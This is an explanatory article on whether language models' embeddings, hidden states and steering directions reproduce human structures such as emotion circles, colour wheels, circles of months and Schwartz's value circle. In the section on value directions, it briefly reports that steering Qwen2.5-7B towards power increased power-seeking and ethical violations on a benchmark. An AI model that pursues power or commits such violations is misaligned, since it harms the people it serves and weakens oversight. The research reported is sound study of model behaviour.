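Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026, *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*) report that emotions form a circle in Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. For each of 27 emotions, they subtracted the average hidden state for neutral comments from the average for comments expressing that emotion. From these differences, they fitted two directions to predict the model's own ratings of how pleasant (valence) and how activating (arousal) each emotion is. In Llama, the directions correlated with the ratings at 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. Fitting the directions to human ratings worked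 about as well.

With only 27 emotions to fit, such high correlations are easy to reach. Sun and colleagues ran a better test on 44,728 English words not used in the fitting. The valence direction correlated with human ratings of these words at 0.71, but the arousal direction at only 0.23. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) cites a study that found the same imbalance in older word embeddings, where valence was among the leading dimensions and arousal was not. It also describes work by Sofroniew and colleagues on a much larger model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which both were leading dimensions and the layout of emotions stayed stable through the middle and late layers. Singh and Chopra also found that emotion structure lasted longer across the layers than colour structure did.

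The evidence that the emotions form a circle is weaker than the evidence for the two axes. Sun and colleagues measured circularity by dividing the emotions' average distance from the centre by the standard deviation of those distances, so a perfect ring would have an infinite score. Llama scored 4.1, Qwen3-8B 3.1 and Qwen3-14B 2.8. For points spread evenly over a filled disc, the average distance is two-thirds of the radius and the standard deviation is 0.236 of it. This gives a score of about 2.8, so only Llama's emotions are clearly more ring-like than a filled disc.

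Choi and Weber's maps look like a V, with neutral at the bottom, pleasant emotions along one arm and unpleasant ones along the other. Human ratings often have this shape too, because strong feelings of either kind are activating and few emotions are intense but neutral. Sun and colleagues found the same link when they *steered* Llama by adding a direction to its hidden states while it wrote. Pushing valence towards either extreme made the text express more arousal. If human ratings form a V, a model that arranged emotions in a perfect circle would match them less well.

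## Why text carries colour geometry, and how values differ

A model trained only on text can learn about colours only from the words that appear near their names. "Crimson" tends to appear near blood and roses, and "turquoise" near lagoons. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains how patterns like these can produce circles, lines and maps. The paper proves its results for word embeddings and finds the same shapes in the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model.

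### From word counts to a circle of months

Karkada and colleagues used 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia. They counted how often each pair of words occurred within 16 words of each other, giving closer pairs more weight. Common words often meet by chance, so they compared each count with what chance would produce. If P(i) is the frequency of word i and P(i, j) the frequency of the pair, the *pointwise mutual information* (PMI) of the two words is

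log (P(i, j) / (P(i) · P(j))).

It is zero if the words appear together as often as they would by chance, positive if they appear together more often, and negative if less often.

Embedding methods such as word2vec in effect give each word a list of numbers, chosen so that the *dot product* of two lists (multiply the matching entries and add up the results) is close to the PMI of the two words. The circles come from the text rather than the method, because the PMI of two months depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. For example, relative to chance, January appears with March about as often as June does with August.

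Four months are enough to show how this produces a circle. Suppose the PMI is 0.9 for a month with itself, 0.4 for months a quarter of a year apart and 0.1 for months half a year apart. These invented figures are all positive because articles that name one month tend to name others. The following embeddings reproduce them:

| Month | Shared | Circle, first axis | Circle, second axis | Zigzag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
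| January | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.22 |
| April | 0.67 | 0 | 0.63 | −0.22 |
| July | 0.67 | −0.63 | 0 | 0.22 |
| October | 0.67 | 0 | −0.63 | −0.22 |

For January and July, for example, the dot product is 0.67² − 0.63² + 0.22², or 0.10. The shared column is the same for every month, so subtracting the average embedding removes it. The next two columns place the months at equal steps around a circle. The zigzag lifts January and July and lowers April and October, which bends the circle into a saddle. The months' real embeddings also form a saddle.

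Karkada and colleagues prove that the same thing happens with any number of words spaced evenly around a cycle, provided PMI depends only on the distance between them. The columns are then cosine and sine waves. On Wikipedia, PMI falls roughly exponentially as months get further apart, which makes the slowest waves the largest. These complete one cycle a year, so plotting the two largest columns against each other gives a circle.

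Historical years do not wrap around, so they form an open curve instead. The slowest wave changes in one direction across the whole period, and the next one rises and then falls. The curve has two small kinks at the world wars, which have an unusual number of Wikipedia articles. The same reasoning, applied to distance in two dimensions, gives a rough map of the American states.

The months still formed a circle in the right order when Karkada and colleagues set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to the chance level. (They left out May because its embedding also reflects the verb "may".) The order came from the months' co-occurrence with other words, such as "ski", which goes with winter, and "beach", which goes with summer. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

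They explain this by a hidden variable, the time of year that a passage is about. In a simple version, a passage about time t contains word i with probability P(i) · (1 + a cos(t − tᵢ)), where tᵢ is the word's own season, written as an angle, and a is how seasonal the words are. If words otherwise occur independently, averaging over the year gives

P(i, j) = P(i) · P(j) · (1 + ½a² cos(tᵢ − tⱼ)).

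The cosine model of people's priorities produced the value circle by the same averaging, with people in place of passages and the directions in which people lean in place of seasons.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) provide further support in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They trained small networks to compress records of which words occur in pieces of internet text, using fewer dimensions than there were words. Correlations between the words produced rings, and clusters of words with related meanings, especially when training penalised large weights.

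### The right order with different distances

Colour names also form a loop. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) put names from an online colour survey into the sentence "The color of the object is ..." and embedded the results with an OpenAI model. The embeddings followed the order of the colour wheel, from red through purple, blue, green, yellow and orange back to red. The choice of names helped, since they had removed greyish and very bright colours, names taken from fruits and gemstones, and some outliers.

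This loop plausibly arises in the same way as the circle of months, but that has not been established. Karkada and colleagues mention colour as a likely further case but tested only time and place. In the experiments of Abdou and colleagues, simple co-occurrence counts matched colour space only weakly. Colour names also appear together for reasons unrelated to how the colours look, as in "red, white and blue". Similar hues may be linked more through words for things that change colour, such as sunsets and ripening fruit, than through colour names appearing with each other.

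A loop can have its points in the right order but the wrong distances between them. In GPT-2, an early language model released by OpenAI in 2019, Modell and colleagues found that the years from 1900 to 1999 lay along a curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99. But later years were further apart, and the distances fitted a logarithmic scale, log(2019 − year), with a correlation of 0.99. On that scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. For colours, they considered a match between the model's distances and those on the hue circle only "weakly plausible".

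Uneven stretching would do little harm to a circle of values, because Schwartz's theory specifies only their order. It is more worrying that, for dates of the year, cosine similarity followed the distance between nearby dates but not between distant ones, because opposite values are as far apart as possible on the circle and their relations are among the most important.

### Why value words may not follow the circle

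For value words to form Schwartz's circle in this way, words for neighbouring values would have to occur together most often and words for opposing values least often. Some writing probably has this pattern. An obituary of a parish priest might mention duty, devotion and humility, while an advertisement for a year abroad might mention adventure, freedom and fun. Each uses words mostly from one part of the circle, just as a passage about skiing tends to use words associated with winter.

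But people also write about values to weigh them against each other, which brings opposites together in the same text. Newspapers discuss liberty and security in the same paragraph, and parenting books discuss whether children should obey or think for themselves. We can show the effect by replacing the four months with openness to change, self-enhancement, conservation and self-transcendence, in that order around the circle. Each keeps a PMI of 0.9 with itself, but the PMI falls to 0.2 for neighbours and rises to 0.5 for opposites.

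The zigzag is now larger than the circle. The squares of its entries add up to 1.0, compared with 0.4 for each of the circle's two columns. For the months, the zigzag's sum was 0.2 and each circle column's was 0.8. The zigzag places openness and conservation at one end and self-enhancement and self-transcendence at the other. A model with this geometry would group values by the question at issue (change or stability, oneself or others) and only weakly by the side a person takes.

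Yeste and Rosso provide some evidence that the pattern of which values occur together in text does not simply reproduce Schwartz's circle. Of the 44,758 sentences they used to train classifiers, only 2,640 (6 per cent) expressed more than one value. They built an alternative arrangement of the values from how often annotators had marked two in the same sentence. Adjusting the classifier's labels with Schwartz's order made them more coherent with the circle, but adjusting them with the alternative arrangement did not. Because they measured coherence against the circle, this result shows only that the two arrangements differ, and co-occurrence could still contain other useful information about values.

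Annotators of the same dataset recorded whether a text presented each value as attained or constrained, and Yeste and Rosso counted the value as present in both cases. Co-occurrence counts also treat a complaint about lost freedom and a celebration of freedom alike, because both are about freedom. This is a further difficulty, since the distinction is essential for working out what a writer cares about.

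### Meaning, priorities and conflict

Two values can be close or distant in at least three senses. They can be similar in *meaning*, if people use the words for them to talk about the same things. People's *priorities* for them can correlate, as they do for neighbours on the value circle. And they can *conflict in a choice*, if an action that serves one harms the other.

Obedience and independence illustrate the difference between what a value means and how much priority people give it. The table gives invented counts of how often each word appears near five other words, along with four people's ratings of its importance.

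| Value word | Near "children" | Near "parents" | Near "rules" | Near "choice" | Near "crowd" | Ratings by four people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience | 8 | 6 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 5, 4, 3, 2 |
| Independence | 7 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 2, 3, 5, 4 |
| Excitement | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 3, 2, 5, 4 |

The counts for obedience and independence have a cosine similarity of 0.82, because both come up in discussions of how to raise children. The similarity for independence and excitement is only 0.36. In the ratings, however, priorities for obedience and independence correlate at −0.80, because the four people disagree about which of them matters more. Priorities for independence and excitement correlate at +0.80, because the two people who favour independence also like excitement.

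Opposites of all kinds have this property. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the example of "the water is hot" and "the water is cold", where the surrounding words are identical, so standard embeddings place "hot" close to "cold". Embeddings can still preserve the difference between them. *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (2026) describes antonyms as sharing a subject but lying at opposite ends of an axis within it. In the table, the counts for "rules" and "choice" form such an axis, but it affects the overall similarity less than the shared subject does.

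Newer embeddings separate opposites better than older ones, though not reliably. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that older embeddings averaged 33.3 per cent on a benchmark of negations and antonyms, the same as guessing, while newer general-purpose ones averaged 58.6 per cent. Sentences from a questionnaire have even more in common than ordinary antonyms, because they share wording and style. Pellert and colleagues, who developed a correction for this, note that raw embeddings rarely produce negative similarities, even though conformity and self-direction correlate negatively in people.

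Conflict between values in a choice is also different from the correlations between them, although Schwartz's theory uses the conflict to explain the correlations. According to Schwartz and Cieciuch, people can pursue neighbouring values, such as hedonism and stimulation, in the same action, but typically not opposing ones, such as stimulation and security. Someone who repeatedly has to choose between two values will probably come to prioritise one of them.

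The link holds only on average. Caring for people and being dependable are neighbours on the circle, yet they conflict for a nurse whose father falls ill after she has promised to cover a colleague's shift. Achievement lies far from benevolence, but a surgeon who masters a difficult operation serves both. Even a complete table of correlations would not show which values a particular action serves.

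This makes values harder than colours to compare with text. Distances between embeddings reflect a kind of similarity, as the colour ratings do, whereas the value circle reflects correlations between priorities. People's judgements of how similar values are in meaning would be a closer counterpart to the colour ratings. Those judgements only modestly predict how close two values are in importance to a person, but they produce a map broadly like Schwartz's, so a model could partly match the circle through meaning alone.

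### How firm the human colour map is

If the noise in human ratings is random, no prediction can have a correlation with them above the square root of their *reliability*, the share of their variation that would recur if the researchers repeated the measurement. GPT-4's correlation of 0.77 with the average ratings of people with typical colour vision therefore implies that those averages have a reliability of at least about 0.77², or 0.59. The true figure may be much higher. It applies to averages over many people, and two individuals may agree less.

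People with red-green colour blindness differ systematically from this average. They lack one of the three types of colour-sensitive cell in the eye, or have one that responds to different wavelengths. Kawakita and colleagues found that unsupervised alignment matched hardly any of the colours of colour-blind participants with those of participants with typical vision. There is therefore no single human colour map, but the main exception has a known physical cause, and researchers can test for it before collecting ratings.

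### How firm the value circle is

The strongest evidence for the value circle is how widely it recurs across cultures. All 49 cultural groups that Schwartz and Cieciuch studied exceeded the 0.90 threshold for agreement with the pooled map on the horizontal dimension, and 40 did on the vertical. This agreement is more impressive because the samples varied so much. They ranged in size from 226 Romanians to 6,867 Americans, most were convenience samples, and in 19 groups the average age was below 25.

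Some of the 19 values are hard to measure. Schwartz and Cieciuch used Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer the items for the same value. Alpha averaged 0.70 across the values but only 0.47 for humility. Humility passed their threshold of 0.60 in just 4 groups, and personal security in 16. Random measurement error multiplies the correlation between two values by the square root of the product of their alphas, so a perfect correlation between humility and a value with an alpha of 0.70 would appear as 0.57. Schwartz and Cieciuch say that humility still falls where the theory places it, and that a value on the border between two regions may be impossible to measure with three very similar items.

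Critics have questioned the circle on statistical grounds. *Investigating the Circumplex Structure of the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ)* (Hinz, Brähler and colleagues, 2005) analysed a representative sample of 1,896 Germans with multidimensional scaling (MDS) and two kinds of factor analysis. The ten original values fitted on a two-dimensional map, but their arrangement differed between methods.

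A more demanding test specifies a circular model in advance and checks whether the correlations fit it. Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012) consider the *quasi-circumplex* the most appropriate version, in which correlations fall with distance around the circle but the spacing can be uneven. *A Test of the Quasi-Circumplex Structure of Human Values* (2007) found little support for it in French and Swiss samples, mainly because the answers did not clearly separate some values. MDS is less strict because it finds the best available map and often uses only the order of the correlations.

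Later work by Schwartz and Cieciuch answers part of this criticism. They tested whether people's answers distinguish neighbouring values within each of the four regions, and in three regions the answers did so in most groups. In the fourth, self-enhancement, the model met all three standards of fit in only 22 of the 49 groups. Adjustments made the fit acceptable in every group, but Schwartz and Cieciuch chose them after seeing where the model failed. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that the questionnaire consistently measured all 19 values among 9,590 people aged 11 to 60. However, Schwartz and Cieciuch still relied on MDS to show that the values form a circle, which distinguishing neighbours cannot establish, so the evidence is strong for the order of the values but weak for an exact circular model.

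The other main objection is that the circle fits less well in poorer countries. Bilsky, Janik and Schwartz (2011), in *The Structural Organization of Human Values*, used three rounds of the European Social Survey and found support for the circle across countries and over time. More developed societies showed fewer deviations from it and a sharper contrast between growth and self-protection. They described the fit in less developed societies as "somewhat less" good, but Strack and Dobewall dispute the word "somewhat" in *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries*. Using 98 samples from 33 countries, they argue that the structure in less developed European countries is an ellipse.

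An ellipse keeps the order of the values but can change the sign of their correlations. Suppose people differ independently on growth versus self-protection, with variance G, and on personal versus social focus, with variance F. Openness to change combines growth with personal focus, and self-enhancement combines self-protection with personal focus. The correlation between them is then

(F − G) / (F + G).

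The correlation is zero on a perfect circle, where F equals G, +0.33 if G is half of F, and −0.33 if G is twice F. Rudnev reports such a change of sign in *Relations between values vary with economic development*. Openness and self-enhancement correlate negatively in France and strongly positively in Slovakia, and across European countries the correlation depends on economic development but not on income inequality. A model whose similarities matched French data closely could therefore match Slovak data less well, even though the values come in the same order in both.

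Rudnev suggests that wealth allows people to develop more complex value systems that depend less on immediate gain. Schwartz and Cieciuch offer a similar explanation for the trouble with self-enhancement, which was worst in the Philippines, in Ghana and among Israeli Arabs. They argue that people may have less reason to distinguish between kinds of self-interest where life is less secure. Development probably doesn't fully explain poor fit. South Korea and Turkey also fell short of 0.90 on the vertical dimension. Their samples had 271 and 343 people, with average ages of 21 and 22.

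Even where the circle fits well, people can have opposite priorities, like the priest and the stockbroker. Two populations could also share exactly the same circle while ranking the values in opposite order. Reversing the sign of every person's centred scores would leave all the correlations unchanged, because the product of two scores stays the same when both change sign.

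## The value circle in embeddings of questionnaire items

Psychologists need thousands of respondents to work out how values are related. But an embedding model can turn each questionnaire item into a list of numbers, and researchers can correlate these lists as if they were human ratings. In the data table, each column is still an item, but each row holds the numbers from one position in the lists instead of one person's answers. The model never answers the questionnaire, so this method shows how values are related but not which ones take priority.

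### Personality items and the missing negative correlations

Psychologists first tried this with personality. *Deep Lexical Hypothesis* (Cutler and Condon, 2022) used 435 adjectives from an older study in which people had described themselves or someone they knew, producing 899 sets of ratings. Cutler and Condon put each adjective into a sentence beginning "Those close to me say I have a", with two blanks before the adjective. A language model computes a list of numbers for each blank as it predicts which words would fit there. They averaged the two lists to represent the adjective.

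For 75 per cent of the 94,395 pairs of adjectives, the correlation had the same sign in the model as in the human ratings. Agreeableness, extraversion and conscientiousness, three of the Big Five traits, also emerged. None of the 18 models Cutler and Condon tried recovered neuroticism or openness as a separate trait.

Most questionnaires consist of whole sentences, which are harder to compare. In *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales*, Hommel and Arslan (2025) report that a standard embedding model gave "I am the life of the party" a cosine similarity of 0.32 with "I make friends easily" and 0.35 with "I keep in the background", which describes the opposite kind of person. Shared wording keeps nearly all such similarities positive. An item about feeling sad was nearly as similar to one about untidiness as to another about depression, only because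 the first two shared the word "often".

This is a serious obstacle for values, because on an evenly spaced circle 95 of the 171 pairs would correlate negatively. Personality researchers had found two ways around it. Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement*, trained a model on about 200,000 pairs of items and the correlations between people's answers to them. They ignored the signs of the correlations, so the model learned how strongly two items are related but not whether they agree or conflict.

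Hommel and Arslan trained their model to give contradictory sentences negative similarities, using about 570,000 sentence pairs already labelled for agreement or contradiction. They then trained it further on correlations from human surveys. They recorded its predictions for 246 other items before collecting answers from 387 people. The predictions correlated at 0.59 with the actual correlations between items, compared with 0.33 for the same model before the extra training. The lower figure is the better guide to what a model learns from ordinary text, since the higher one also reflects what it learned from human answers.

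### Subtracting the average item

Pellert and colleagues obtained negative correlations without any extra training. Their method, SQuID (Survey and Questionnaire Item Embeddings Differentials), subtracts the average embedding of the 57 PVQ-RR items from each item's embedding. This removes whatever the items have in common, including their style and the phrase "it is important to". They then average the three resulting embeddings for each value and correlate the 19 averages.

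SQuID subtracts each embedding dimension's average over the 57 items from that dimension's values. This is the same operation as centring people's ratings by subtracting each respondent's average, with dimensions in place of respondents.

As with people's ratings, centring makes the similarities negative on average, whatever the embeddings contain. Suppose n embeddings v₁, ..., vₙ all have length L and add up to zero. The squared length of their sum is then zero too, and multiplying it out gives

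0 = nL² + (the sum of vᵢ · vⱼ over all i and j that differ).

That sum has n(n − 1) terms, so the average dot product is −L²/(n − 1). Dividing by L² turns dot products into cosines:

average cosine = −1/(n − 1).

For 57 items this is −0.018, or approximately that for real embeddings, whose lengths differ somewhat after centring.

Suppose the embedding of excitement is (4, 2, 1), pleasure is (4, 1, 2), obedience is (4, −2, −1) and tradition is (4, −1, −2). The first number represents what the items have in common. Centring removes it by subtracting the average embedding, (4, 0, 0), from each item.

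| Pair | Cosine before centring | Cosine after centring |
|---|---|---|
| Excitement–pleasure | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Obedience–tradition | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Excitement–tradition | 0.57 | −0.80 |
| Pleasure–obedience | 0.57 | −0.80 |
| Excitement–obedience | 0.52 | −1.00 |
| Pleasure–tradition | 0.52 | −1.00 |

The centred cosines average −1/3, as the formula requires for four embeddings. If we swapped the embeddings of pleasure and obedience, the average would still be −1/3, but excitement would have a cosine of 0.80 with obedience and −1.00 with pleasure. Centring therefore guarantees some negative cosines, but which pairs have them depends on the embeddings. Negative cosines count as evidence that a model has recovered the value circle only if they occur between values that are opposite each other on the circle.

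In this example, the pairs keep the same order of similarity after centring. Real embeddings can change order. If m is the average embedding and cᵢ is what distinguishes item i from it, the dot product of two uncentred embeddings is

m · m + m · cᵢ + m · cⱼ + cᵢ · cⱼ.

The first term is the same for every pair. The next two are larger for items with typical wording, which makes those items look similar to every other item. Only the last term depends on how the distinctive parts of the two items compare, and only that term remains after centring.

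In the March 2026 version of their paper, Pellert and colleagues also applied SQuID to three personality questionnaires. It widened the range of correlations in all three, although a wider range does not by itself make the correlations more accurate.

### How closely the embeddings match

Pellert and colleagues tested five embedding models. Linq-Embed-Mistral has about 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and Google has not disclosed the size of its Gemini model. The other three, which include Wulff and Mata's mpnet-personality, have between 0.1 and 0.6 billion. The table shows the average consistency of the items for each value (Cronbach's alpha) and how well each model's map matched the human one after Procrustes alignment (Tucker's phi).

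| Source | Average alpha | Phi, first dimension | Phi, second dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linq-Embed-Mistral | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Gemini | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| KaLM | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Jina | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| mpnet-personality | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| People in 49 groups | 0.70 | – | – |
| Random numbers | −0.05 | – | – |

Linq-Embed-Mistral clearly did best. This is probably not just luck, because it was also the leading open model on a general benchmark of sentence similarity when Pellert and colleagues chose it. Across the 171 pairs of values, the model's correlations between values correlated at 0.74 with the human ones, so they account for 55 per cent of the variation. Sampling error can explain little of the other 45 per cent, because the human data come from more than 53,000 people.

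A phi of 0.88 or 0.82 is far better than chance. Randomly shuffling the values on an evenly spaced circle, then rotating the result to fit the original as well as possible, would give an average phi of about 0.27. The match is still looser than is usual between human groups. Linq-Embed-Mistral exceeded 0.90 on neither dimension, while all 49 groups in Schwartz and Cieciuch's data exceeded it on at least one. Pellert and colleagues call the similarity "fair", but the range they cite for that description starts at 0.85, which is above the lower of the two values.

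mpnet-personality may have performed poorly because it learned to ignore the sign of a correlation, which could lead it to place opposed items close together instead of on opposite sides of the circle.

The correlation of 0.74 does not in itself show that the model represents the values as a circle. Suppose a model only sorted the values into four groups, with a similarity of 1 for every pair within a group and 0 for every other pair. (Here openness to change includes hedonism, self-enhancement includes face, and conservation includes humility.) These similarities would still correlate at 0.61 with those of an evenly spaced circle, even though they would not show which groups were opposed. The grouping could come largely from shared vocabulary, since the items for the three kinds of universalism, for instance, cover related subjects.

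The maps provide better evidence, because groups in the wrong places would lower phi. On the map from Linq-Embed-Mistral, the universalism values lie roughly opposite the power values, and self-direction lies opposite conformity, as the theory predicts. But four groups can be arranged around a circle in only three distinct ways, so a model with the right groups has a one-in-three chance of ordering them correctly by luck. The order of the values within the groups would be a harder test. Pellert and colleagues compare individual positions mainly by eye, a kind of check that Acton and Revelle found unreliable.

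The embeddings place some values, including interpersonal conformity, power-resources and universalism-tolerance, almost exactly where the human map does, and the two security values are also close to their human positions. Stimulation is the clearest exception, since it is much closer to hedonism in the embeddings than on the human map. The two are also neighbours in Schwartz's theory, so this distorts the spacing more than the order. It probably happens because people describe excitement and pleasure in similar language, even though someone who wants a comfortable life may not want much adventure.

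The roundness of the map is weak evidence too. When Pellert and colleagues replaced MDS with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the embeddings vary most, the values clustered similarly but looked less like a circle. MDS tends to spread points over a round area when it flattens data with many dimensions, so the positions of the values are more informative than their outline.

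The closest comparison for colour is GPT-4's correlation of 0.77 with human ratings. Pellert and colleagues used the labels in all their comparisons, so they have no result equivalent to GPT-4's matching of colours without labels.

### What consistency measures

The title of Pellert and colleagues' paper describes the embeddings as "on par with human data". This is true of the average alpha, but for people alpha reflects how consistently they answer, whereas for embeddings it is high if the three items for a value resemble each other. A bad questionnaire that repeated one item three times for each value would therefore get a perfect alpha from an embedding model.

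A high alpha also does not imply that the values form a circle, because alpha only compares items for the same value. The Jina model's average alpha was 0.67, close to the human figure, but its map matched the human map poorly on the first dimension.

Among the individual values, humility had the lowest alpha both for people (0.47) and for Linq-Embed-Mistral (0.46), and universalism-nature had the highest for both (0.83 and 0.92). Across all 19 values, the two sets of alphas correlate at 0.81, or 0.70 without humility. People therefore tend to answer more consistently about values whose items are more alike in meaning, which suggests that their answers also depend on how the items are worded.

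### Whether the models had read the theory

The PVQ-RR and many descriptions of Schwartz's theory are freely available online, so the models' training data may have included both. Pellert and colleagues doubt that this is a crucial problem, because their input did not mention that they wanted to reconstruct the circle. They supplied the items either alone or with the questionnaire's standard instructions.

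This reply is not enough, because a model's training text can improve its results on a test without any instruction about the test's purpose. If many articles discuss tradition and conformity together because Schwartz placed them together, the embeddings of the two may become more similar. Hommel and Arslan raise a related concern about personality items, which appear next to each other in public collections.

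The differences between the models make simple memorisation less likely. All five probably had some text about values research in their training data, but only one produced a map close to the human one. It is also hard to see how a model could turn a published table of correlations into suitable embeddings for 57 separate sentences. Training on text about the theory could still have helped the better models more.

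New data can rule out some forms of memorisation. Hommel and Arslan used items from published questionnaires, but their predictions could not have come from memorised correlations because nobody had yet collected the answers. For values, researchers could write new portraits and collect answers to them, but the theory would still be in the training data. A model trained only on text from before 1992, when Schwartz presented the circle, would avoid both problems. Cutler and Condon point out that their method can be applied to historical text.

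### Wording and motivation

Embeddings might also match human answers because the answers depend on wording. Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Survey Responses*, call this the *semantic theory of survey response*. Anyone who agrees that today is Monday will also agree that tomorrow is Tuesday, and someone who likes working at a company will probably deny wanting to leave it. Researchers could have predicted these correlations from the sentences alone.

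Arnulf and colleagues tested the idea with two older measures of similarity in meaning, one based on word use in newspapers and press releases and the other on a dictionary-like database. In three surveys about leadership and motivation at work, these measures explained between 47 and 79 per cent of the variation in the correlations between items. When the analysis also included which scale each item belonged to, the range rose to 68 to 87 per cent.

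The highest figure for wording alone, 79 per cent, came from 1,649 employees' ratings of their managers, and it depended partly on the researchers' knowledge. The algorithms could not recognise opposites, so Arnulf and colleagues made the similarities negative for two passive styles of leadership, which in theory should conflict with the others. This gave the right sign to 255 of the 264 negative correlations. The result shows that wording can predict the strength of the correlations, but the researchers took the main oppositions from theory.

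Later work extended the claim across languages. *Measuring the menu, not the food* (Arnulf, Olsson and Nimon, 2024) reviews a comparison of people from China, Pakistan, India, Germany, Norway and English-speaking countries. Similarities calculated from the English items predicted the patterns in all the groups, and the review attributes the slightly worse fit in other languages to imprecise translation. It concludes that many surveys measure how people talk about something (the menu) rather than the thing itself (the food).

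*Culture Blind Leadership Research* explains that the theory applies to how answers relate to each other, not to how high they are. We can predict from the wording which other answers a person is likely to give if they care about tradition, but not whether they care about it. The value circle, unlike a priority profile, also concerns relations between answers, so wording may explain it. If it does, a match between embeddings and human correlations would mainly show that models and people understand the sentences in the same way, and would be much weaker evidence about what motivates people.

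For values, however, wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In a personality test taken by 5,332 students, Arnulf and colleagues' measures of similarity in meaning explained only 0.4 per cent of the variation in correlations. Better embeddings would probably raise that figure, given what Cutler and Condon found for adjectives, but the result shows that people's answers can have a clear structure that crude similarity in meaning does not predict. And while Monday logically implies that Tuesday comes next, caring about tradition does not logically exclude caring about novelty, so a person could give both the highest rating without misunderstanding either item. If people who value one tend to give less weight to the other, their reasons probably have something to do with how they live.

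Meaning and motivation may also be connected. In the 1970s, Roy D'Andrade and Richard Shweder argued that personality ratings reflect people's ideas about which descriptions belong together more than they reflect the behaviour of the person being rated. Cutler and Condon instead interpret the overlap through the *lexical hypothesis*, which holds that languages develop words for the differences between people that matter most. On this view, the structure in language comes from the structure in people, so a model that learns it from text has indirectly learned something about them. The correlation of 0.74 fits both interpretations equally well.

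Differences between countries can help to show whether the wording of the items determines the answers. If it did, the same items should be related in much the same way everywhere, but Rudnev found that openness to change and self-enhancement conflict in France and go together in Slovakia. Poor translation could disturb the pattern in a few languages, but there is no obvious reason why the disturbance would follow economic development, as the correlation between these two values does.

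The embeddings of the English items give only one correlation for that pair of values, so its sign must be wrong for at least one of the two countries. Pellert and colleagues propose comparing the embeddings with each of the 49 cultures' maps separately. If a model matched some cultures much better than others, this would show whose version of the circle it had learned. A comparison with the pooled data cannot show this.

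## The value circle in hidden states and steering directions

Most writing implies what a person finds important instead of stating it as questionnaire items do, so a model that learned values from ordinary text would have to recognise them when they are only implied. Researchers therefore also look for the value circle in a model's hidden states while it processes arguments or answers that express a value. They summarise each value by a *value direction*, which separates the hidden states for text expressing that value from those for other text. They can also add the direction to the hidden states to test whether this changes the model's behaviour.

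### Finding and using a value direction

Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, collected 26,334 opening messages that people had sent to chatbots and had language models answer them. For each of Schwartz's ten original values, GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers into those that expressed the value and those that did not. Han and colleagues averaged the hidden states within each answer and then across each set. The value direction v is the difference between the two averages:

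v = (mean for answers that express the value) − (mean for answers that do not).

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers. If answers expressing security averaged (5, 3) and the others averaged (2, 2), the direction for security would be (3, 1). To steer the model towards security, researchers add a multiple of this direction at every word the model processes:

new hidden state = old hidden state + αv.

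A larger α has a stronger effect but makes the model worse at other tasks. Han and colleagues therefore used the largest α that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge by less than five points.

Steering Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct towards a value raised its score for that value on the Portrait Values Questionnaire by an average of 1.86 points on the six-point scale. Directions taken from English answers also raised the scores in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean, by 1.29 to 2.13 points. Han and colleagues had used the same questionnaire to choose which layer to steer, which inflates these gains, but the directions also worked on a benchmark that measures power-seeking and ethical violations. Steering towards power increased both, and steering towards benevolence reduced both.

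The directions for different values are similar, because each separates text that expresses a value from text that doesn't. *VIAS* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which the directions for 21 values that organisations might want a model to follow had an average similarity between 0.91 and 0.94 in three models. This is as one would expect, since the examples all contrast complying with a value and violating it. As with questionnaire items, researchers have to subtract the average before comparing values, which makes some of the similarities negative whatever the model has learned.

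### Twenty values on an ideal circle

*Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian et al., 2026) tested whether value directions form Schwartz's circle. It used his 19 refined values and a twentieth added by other researchers, universalism-objectivity (the pursuit of truth and an unbiased view). Each of its 26,428 examples contains a question, an answer that appeals to a value and an answer meant to be neutral.

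The examples came mostly (96.6 per cent) from Touché, a collection of arguments from religious texts, newspaper editorials, political discussions and similar sources. Three crowdworkers had labelled each argument with the values behind it. Abootorabi and colleagues turned the conclusion of each argument into a question and used the argument as the value-expressing answer. A language model wrote the neutral answer, which might be an objection that a policy costs too much or has not worked elsewhere.

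They sampled 200 examples for each value and computed that value's direction at one layer. After subtracting the average direction, they calculated the cosine similarity of all 190 pairs of values. They compared these similarities with those on an ideal circle, where neighbouring values are 18 degrees apart and values k steps apart have a similarity of cos(18° × k). The table shows the Spearman correlations with this circle for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-9B.

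| Source of the directions | Method | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states for value-expressing answers, with nothing subtracted from each | None | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Differences between hidden states | SAS | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| | CAA | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| | SphericalSteer | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| | ODESteer | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Optimisation on the model's outputs | BiPO | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| | OPT | 0.11 | 0.06 |
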